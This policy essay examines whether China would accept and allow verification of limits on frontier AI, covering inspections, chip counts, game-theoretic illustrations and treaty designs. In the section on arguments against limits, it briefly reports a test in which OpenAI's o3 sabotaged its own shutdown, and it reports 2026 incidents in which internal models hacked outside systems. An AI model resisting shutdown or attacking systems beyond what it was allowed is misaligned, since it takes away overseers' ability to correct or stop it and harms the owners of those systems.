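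*Recent work on AI workload verification*, a 2026 survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat a complete shutdown as the reliable fallback. A shutdown would be very expensive for China, because its AI Plus plan depends on running existing models across the economy.

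Insiders might reveal violations that technical monitoring misses. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider interviews and whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but say their value depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. It also suggests cash rewards like those of the American securities regulator, which has paid informants over $2 billion since 2010.

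### China's own chips

A growing share of China's chips will never appear in TSMC's records. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 28 percent of the market, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) ("Nvidia's share of China's data-centre AI chip market falls to 34%, shipments down 44% year on year"). Nvidia's shipments fell by 44 percent to 678,000. Alibaba, Baidu and several smaller Chinese companies also design AI chips.

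If 2 percent of Huawei's chips from those six months went missing, a secret project would have about 11,400. That is nearly enough for the 10²⁶ run in the example, but the run would take longer because most Huawei chips are slower than an H100. They also generally use more power for the same work, which would make the site easier to spot.

Outsiders disagree on how many AI chips China has. Epoch AI's count attributes 1.12 million to the country, but IDC's figures imply that companies shipped about two million there in half a year. The two counts probably cover different dates and define "AI chip" differently. A treaty would have to settle that definition before anyone could say whether China had declared all its chips.

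For now, the weakness of Chinese chips limits the problem. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese companies still rely mainly on Nvidia for their most advanced models, even though domestic chips make up more than half of China's AI chip market. The problem will grow as Chinese chip factories improve.

Inspectors working inside the chip factories could solve much of this problem. Advanced chip plants are huge and complex, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't expect anyone to be able to build one in secret in the next few years. China's imports of memory chips and manufacturing equipment would provide a rough check on how many chips it could have made. But Beijing would have to open companies under American sanctions to inspectors who might report to Washington, and the inspectors' findings would show how well the export controls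 were working.

Smuggled Nvidia chips create a different obstacle. A Chinese company that declared them would be admitting that it or its suppliers had evaded American law. Without an amnesty, the company would have good reason to hide them even if Beijing wanted to comply.

### Secrecy

Foreign inspection is possible in China, which already admits inspectors to its chemical plants. *Local detours on a narrow path* also points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors work with two Chinese government bodies in the civil nuclear industry. But as a recognised nuclear power, China chooses which of its nuclear sites to offer for inspection. Verifying an AI limit would require inspectors to look for sites that China had not offered.

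Data centres are also more sensitive than most chemical plants. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Inspectors checking the size of a training run could learn how quickly China can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Beijing could exclude military sites from inspection, but those sites would then be an obvious place to hide a secret project.

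Whistleblowers would face much greater danger in China than in the United States. Under Chinese criminal law, passing state secrets to foreigners can bring a life sentence, and the authorities have wide discretion over what counts as secret. Beijing could pass a law to protect people who reported violations to a treaty body, but few engineers would trust it to keep them and their families safe. The most useful informants might be Chinese researchers who had already moved abroad.

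### Limits on research

A ban on research into better algorithms would be far harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study which found that researchers had developed around half of the technical advances behind DeepSeek's V3 and Meta's Llama 3 models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. That much equipment costs about $250,000 and would fit in an office. According to the paper, no known method could reliably find every such cluster.

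Cheats would still face some obstacles. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers need bigger clusters to find out which ones scale. If they used a monitored cluster, inspectors could examine the training code for unfamiliar methods. This would stop China from applying secret discoveries in its declared data centres, but inspectors couldn't check the code in a hidden one.

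The people who can advance the frontier are also few, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide, so investigators would know whom to watch. However, several of the paper's 28 methods, including sting operations against scientists, are hard to imagine in China. Watching people will also reveal less as AI does more of the research, because a secret project would need fewer scientists who might talk. American spies might still learn of such a project but could struggle to prove it publicly without exposing their sources.

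### Is verification impossible?

The American think tank IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calls it "nearly impossible" to verify who uses American chips in China, and for what, because others can quietly divert the chips or gain access to them. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports a broader complaint that Beijing has a long history of deception in arms control.

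The warning from IAPS concerns export controls, which China opposes and has no duty to help enforce. Under a treaty, China would have agreed to admit inspectors, and turning them away would itself be grounds for suspicion. IAPS also first published Avellar and Grunewald's study, which says its methods could help monitor future AI agreements. China would still have to cooperate, and a treaty can't guarantee that.

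Baker and colleagues make the best case that verification could work. They propose six largely independent layers of checks, using chip security features, network taps, other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from a research group at Oxford, also finds workable schemes under pessimistic assumptions, though these require special hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked.

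Layers of verification help because a cheat has to defeat all of them. If three methods each had an even chance of catching a violation, and they failed for unrelated reasons, a cheat would escape all three only one time in eight. In China the failures might well be related, because the same government could alter electricity records, coach employees before interviews and keep a building off the list of declared sites. Beijing has less control over foreign intelligence gathering, so verification would depend heavily on it. Baker and colleagues accept that a cheat could probably get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

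How much doubt to accept is a political decision. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not determine which number was right. The two governments failed to agree and settled for a partial ban. He expects a similar argument over AI, in which more access reduces uncertainty about cheating but increases fear of spying.

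Detecting a forbidden training run quickly matters as much as detecting it with certainty. Inspectors who discover the run after the model is finished may be too late, because the owners can copy the model to other sites within hours.

A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP or higher could be verified in China if inspectors can enter data centres and chip factories. A 10²⁴ limit or a research ban would be closer to impossible to verify, because a government determined to cheat would have a good chance of hiding a small project. Even then, hidden work on a few hundred chips might advance slowly enough for the agreement to be worth having.

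### Who would let whom in?

Chinese scholars have begun to discuss verification in detail. Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong are among the Chinese co-authors of *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), which discusses checks through oversight, technical proof and the computing infrastructure itself, and recommends research that both countries can trust. Its stated purpose is to support dialogue, and it says that finding acceptable arrangements will take more testing and talks with the authorities, so it doesn't commit Beijing to anything.

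Chinese officials have said much less about verifying an AI limit, but they have reacted to one of the devices. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, after American politicians proposed tracking the location of exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The proposal, the Chip Security Act, was still before Congress in April 2026, according to WiredGov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Beijing would probably reject any device that Washington designed alone. It might accept one that engineers from both countries built and tested together, if American data centres had to use it too.

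The United States would also find it hard to accept Chinese inspectors. It rejected inspections of its biological laboratories in 2001 partly to protect trade secrets, and a 1998 law lets the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection on national security grounds. AI companies would fear the theft of their models, and some of their data centres serve the American armed forces. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, Chinese inspectors would see all the code and data for medium-sized training runs. The Trump administration has not offered anything like this.

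Under a 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range ground-launched missiles, the United States let Soviet and later Russian inspectors spend thirteen years outside a rocket plant in Magna, Utah, checking what came through the gates. American inspectors did the same at a Soviet plant in Votkinsk. An AI agreement could start with a similar exchange. Each country's inspectors would count the chips entering and leaving the other's largest data centres, but would not see any models. The counts would not show what the chips were used for, but they would make it harder for either country to move chips to a secret site.

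## What would change Beijing's answer?

Beijing would be more likely to accept a limit on frontier AI if it feared the race more, expected to lose it, or got better terms. It would also have to trust the United States not to cheat. Most proposals for persuading China improve one of these conditions but worsen another.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose China's leaders score the possible outcomes. Leading the world in AI is worth 100 to them, being beaten is worth 0, and being frozen in second place by a treaty is worth 30. A catastrophe, such as losing control of a superintelligence, costs 200 and can happen only in a race. These numbers are invented, and serve only to show which changes would matter. The value of racing is

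100 × (chance of winning) − 200 × (risk of catastrophe).

With a 50% chance of winning and a 5% risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 50 − 10 = 40. The treaty is worth only 30, so China refuses it.

| Situation | Racing | Treaty | China's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 30 | Refuse |
| Risk of catastrophe rises to 15% | 20 | 30 | Accept |
| Chance of winning falls to 30% | 20 | 30 | Accept |
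| Equal terms make the treaty worth 45 | 40 | 45 | Accept |
| Risk is 15%, but the United States has a 40% chance of cheating undetected | 20 | 18 | Refuse |

In the last row, China gets 30 if the United States complies and 0 if it secretly pulls ahead, so the treaty is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

The same calculation can be done for the United States. Suppose that, because it is ahead, it gives itself an 80% chance of winning, and that it values a treaty that preserves its lead at 65 and one on equal terms at 55. With a 5% risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 70, so it would refuse both treaties. With a 15% risk, racing is worth 50, so it would accept either, but only if it thought China was unlikely to cheat.

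| Treaty, with a 15% risk of catastrophe | Chance of American cheating that China would tolerate | Chance of Chinese cheating that the US would tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Preserves the American lead | 33% | 23% |
| Equal terms | 56% | 9% |

Fairer terms make China more forgiving and the United States less so. An equal treaty would therefore need very good verification to satisfy Washington.

The two governments' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 130%, so at least one of them is overconfident. If both put the American chance at 70% and the Chinese chance at 30%, racing would be worth 60 to Washington and 20 to Beijing. Both would then accept a freeze that preserved the American lead, even with a 5% risk of catastrophe. Disagreement about who is likely to win can therefore prevent a deal that both would otherwise accept.

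Published models reach similar results. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. They vary how bad a catastrophe would be and how far apart the two countries are. If both governments think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If they think it would be somewhat less bad, both would rather pause together than race, but each fears being the only one to stop. If they think it would be less bad still, the leader may pause while the follower races to overtake it, or both may race. Both are most likely to race when they are nearly level. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calculates that a perceived 10% chance of catastrophe could be enough to keep both sides in an agreement. That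 assumes winning is worth only moderately more to them than the present balance of power, and that cheating first wouldn't raise the cheater's chance of winning above 75%.

Beijing's answer depends as much on the value of winning as on the risk. The Cairo Review criticises the common American belief that whoever first builds something like AGI wins. If Chinese leaders also doubted this and valued leading at 70 instead of 100, racing would be worth 25 at the starting point and they would accept the freeze.

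### Tighter chip controls

McGuire thinks Washington could change Beijing's calculation in three ways. It could loosen its chip controls and hope that China then keeps an agreement, tighten them to widen the American lead, or wait for an AI version of the Cuban Missile Crisis. He recommends tightening, because he thinks China won't accept real limits while it believes it can catch up. He argues that if the gap were large and growing, Beijing would welcome a negotiation that placed even modest limits on American models. He thinks it would also be more likely to comply, because it would fear being caught cheating by superior American AI.

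Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, offers some evidence for this approach in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026). The Party advisers, laboratory directors and strategists he met in China all complained about American controls, then asked to shift the conversation from competition to managed risk. Beall concludes that pressure is working. The complaints suggest that the controls hurt, but the request is weaker evidence that pressure is working, because McGuire himself says Beijing has long wanted a dialogue on AI safety and sees it as a way to get technology.

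In the illustration, pressure lowers China's chance of winning to 30%, which makes racing worth only 20. But pressure also makes second place worse. If the treaty froze China two years behind, China might value it at 15 instead of 30, and would then refuse again. Pressure also makes the United States less willing to sign. If Washington became 95% sure of winning, racing would be worth 85 to it. McGuire's plan depends on Washington accepting limits at that point.

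Pressure also reinforces Beijing's belief that American proposals for restraint are attempts to contain China. Stan reported that when Amodei combined a slowdown with tighter chip controls, the Chinese reply was to call the plan a Cold War script. A government that reads American proposals this way will also expect the United States to cheat. McGuire could reply that Beijing was suspicious before the controls and would stay suspicious without them. Lifting them probably would not earn Beijing's trust, but tightening them further could make trust harder to build.

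In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) accept that China will never agree to permanent second place, and propose threatening to throttle trade to win a mutual deal. This is a better design than McGuire's because it makes refusal worse for China without making the treaty worse. But China can retaliate. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, which American manufacturers need, and suspended them within weeks as part of a trade truce. Beijing would also have to believe that the pressure would stop once it signed.

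### Relief from chip controls

Offering China chips in return for restraint would raise the value of the treaty, but it is unclear how much China wants them. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) complained that the Trump administration had allowed sales of AI chips that China "doesn't even want". In November 2026 Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for Nvidia's H200, the best chip that China can buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne. Yet AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* cites reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s. Both could be true at different times, and the companies may want American chips more than the government does, because the government is trying to build up domestic suppliers.

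Beijing would probably value chip-making machines more. But they would help China make its own chips, which would make it easier for China to leave the treaty later.

Relief also makes cheating more dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* gives an example in which a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had paused. With as much computing power as the leader, the follower would need only 4.4 months, and deterring a secret advance would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The calculation is illustrative, but it shows a real drawback of treating the two countries equally.

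AI Frontiers suggests a compromise of pegging the quality of exported chips to that of China's own, which would keep the American advantage in computing power fixed. Washington might accept that more easily than open sales, but Beijing would see it as a formal commitment to second place. Renting computing power to China in stages might work better, because the United States could cut off access if China broke the agreement. China would need some protection against a cut-off for other reasons, such as a dispute over Taiwan.

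### A treaty that waits for danger

A conditional treaty, advocated in a 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post, would commit both countries now but limit development only when models came close to threatening the world. Safety institutes from many countries, including China, would judge when a model was too dangerous. Governments would enforce the limit by controlling computing power on equal terms, replacing the current American controls. One advantage is that governments would not need to agree on when superintelligence will arrive. A government that thinks the danger is decades away should expect few restrictions until then.

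A limit that takes effect only when a model reaches a set danger level should also appeal to Beijing because American models would probably reach that level first. The limit would then stop the United States while China was still free to catch up. Washington would object for the same reason unless the limit applied to both countries as soon as either reached that level, but that version would keep China in second place.

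The trigger is the weak point. China might dismiss a warning from American companies as an exaggeration meant to protect their lead. A model might also pass the danger level before anyone noticed, as Xue Lan warned in Hong Kong. Since OpenAI has already rated its own models as critically dangerous in cyberattacks, negotiators might first have to argue over whether the condition had been met.

A treaty that ends on a known date raises fewer such problems. Finke recommends a fixed period of limits, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. China should find it easier to accept second place for two or three years than indefinitely. A short pause may also be easier to sustain. In the *Agreements Have a Clock* example, both countries have reason to cooperate for about 19 months. After that, growing computing power would let either country make a secret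 advance too quickly for the other to respond at an acceptable cost. If both countries do verified safety research, the period grows to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32. Plan A's five-year pause would require cooperation to last much longer. However, companies that expected the limits to end could spend the time preparing for a bigger race.

### Small steps

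Some American analysts would start with the kind of commitments China already makes. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published before the September talks, proposed five:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety problems
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down
- a regular working group on the pace of development
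- a commitment to publish research on keeping AI under control
- a joint statement by the two presidents

The phrase "genuine security threat" came from China. A post by the state broadcaster, CCTV, set out two conditions for talks with the United States. The two sides should separate real threats from technological competition, and Washington should prove that any rules bind its own companies. The Center for American Progress argues that Washington has mostly met the second condition, because the administration's "de facto licensing system" restricts American models more than Chinese ones. But that system is secret, so it gives Beijing little proof that American companies are bound.

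Small steps could change what Beijing believes about the risk, even if they wouldn't change who wins a race. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls honestly showing what American researchers are seeing "a huge way to influence China". The Center for American Progress suggests briefing Chinese officials on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It also appeals to the Party's interest in survival, since an AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. Beijing probably sees an American laboratory as the most likely source of such an AI, so it has a strong reason to want limits on American companies and might accept limits of its own in return.

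The main weakness of this approach is that it is slow. Three years after the two presidents first agreed to talk about AI, they have produced nothing above the second rung, and AI is advancing much faster than the diplomacy. McGuire adds that China used the 2024 talks to complain about chip controls. Still, the steps require little, and an agreed definition of a dangerous incident would be useful in almost any later treaty.

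### The case against any limit

In *AI Dialogue with China*, R Street, an American think tank that favours free markets, supports talks and crisis hotlines but warns against signing anything binding. It gives two examples of treaties that failed the countries that kept them. Japan left the naval limits of the 1920s and built freely, while the other signatories had planned their fleets around the treaty. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention and cheated. R Street thinks the problem would be worse with AI, which has no measurable equivalent of a battleship's tonnage.

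Both examples are weaker than they look. The United States still outbuilt Japan within a few years. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so its failure mainly shows the danger of treaties without inspection. Inspectors could count chips much as they once measured ships, but better algorithms would gradually make the count less informative.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further and reject any negotiated limit. They say China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat and because slowing everyone down helps whoever is behind. They expect American courts to enforce a treaty at home and the Party to block enforcement in China. They want the United States to deny China chips, machines and talent, and to develop AI as quickly as possible.

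The point about enforcement is the most serious. An American company that broke the limit would have to worry about lawsuits, journalists and its own staff, while a Chinese company protected by the Party would not. In the illustration, the United States would abandon an equal treaty if it thought the chance of Chinese cheating was more than 9%, and few American officials today would put it that low.

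Dodge and Hochberg are less convincing about what China wants. If Beijing saw an AI limit as an easy way to slow its rival, it could have welcomed the September calls and asked for better terms, but it attacked the calls. Their own evidence also weakens the case for speed. In a test they cite by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI behaviour, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in seven. Denying China chips would not reduce that danger in American laboratories. Racing makes sense only if the risk of losing control is small or American companies can fix the problem without slowing down, and the heads of several of those companies now doubt that they can.

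### Would a crisis change minds?

McGuire notes that American–Soviet nuclear talks had produced nothing substantial before the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Within ten months of the crisis, the two countries agreed on a hotline and the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Finke cites President Kennedy's estimate that the crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war, and argues that strong beliefs like this later made inspections acceptable. If Chinese leaders put the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in three, racing would be worth about −17 to them, and they would accept almost any treaty they trusted.

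However, the Cuban missile crisis achieved less than the story suggests. Negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, so the leaders were finishing work that was already well advanced. The treaty allowed underground tests, and the Soviet stockpile roughly quadrupled over the next ten years. Soviet leaders had backed down from a position of weakness and were determined not to do so again. China would probably be the weaker side in an AI crisis too. When Beall remarked that the superpowers took more than a decade after the crisis to build nuclear coordination, a Chinese counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

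McGuire says Chinese leaders have never had a comparable experience, but they came close in 1969. After border clashes with the Soviet Union, they feared a nuclear attack, and most of the leadership left Beijing that October. China responded by digging shelters and improving relations with the United States, but it did not seek limits on nuclear weapons.

The AI incidents of 2026 have not produced a limit either. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked outside systems. Both paused training on new models, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. The incidents frightened many researchers and may have helped bring about the US–China incident channel, a rough equivalent of the 1963 hotline. But Amodei acknowledges that the OpenAI attack injured nobody and did little economic damage. It also happened at an American company, so Chinese leaders could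 treat it as someone else's failure.

A similar incident in China might have more effect, though Beijing might keep it secret. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, say that Beijing's rejection of a slowdown probably reflects current politics and may change as Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If those companies are four to seven months behind, they should match the abilities of the July models between November 2026 and February 2027.

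A shock could also make China race harder. If an American model disabled a Chinese power grid, Beijing might see it as an attack. A frightening demonstration would also show how valuable the technology was. If it raised the risk of catastrophe to 15% but also raised the value of leading from 100 to 150, racing would be worth 45 and China would refuse the freeze. The best crisis for arms control, which nobody can plan for, would be one that clearly came from a loss of control, hurt both countries and gave neither an advantage.

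### Would Washington accept a limit?

The current American government would almost certainly refuse. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). At Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Chinese critics say that no American company will really slow down. Each side cites the other's expected refusal, but neither has tested it with a formal offer.

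American supporters of pacing mostly want a treaty that preserves their country's lead. Amodei wants to slow down without giving up that lead, and places coordination with authoritarian governments last of his three steps. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. This position is reasonable for people who fear how the Party would use advanced AI, but Beijing has already rejected similar terms. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

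Public opinion might support a future president who sought a binding agreement. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. But voters who want slower progress may not want Chinese inspectors in American data centres. A formal treaty would also need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and Beijing would know that the next president might withdraw from it.

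### Signs that Beijing was moving

Speeches about human control of AI are poor evidence that Beijing would accept a limit on development, because it has used that language since 2023 without accepting one. Actions that require Beijing to give something up, or that it would have little reason to take unless it were willing to accept a limit, would be stronger evidence.

| Sign | What it would suggest | How it could mislead |
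|---|---|---|
| The foreign ministry names its terms for a mutual limit | Beijing is ready to bargain | The terms could be impossible to meet |
| The new AI law covers training as well as public release | Leaders worry about the models themselves | The rules might mainly concern political control |
| A Chinese company delays a model for safety reasons, and state media report it | China has found evidence of danger at home | The real cause might be a shortage of chips |
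| Engineers from leading laboratories join the dialogue with Washington | Beijing wants to discuss technical limits | They might come mainly to learn about American models |
| China tests monitoring equipment with Americans in one of its data centres | It is considering inspection | One chosen site would reveal little about the rest |

A sudden burst of very large training runs would be harder to interpret. Beijing might have decided to race, or it might be finishing its work before signing an agreement, as it did with the nuclear test ban.
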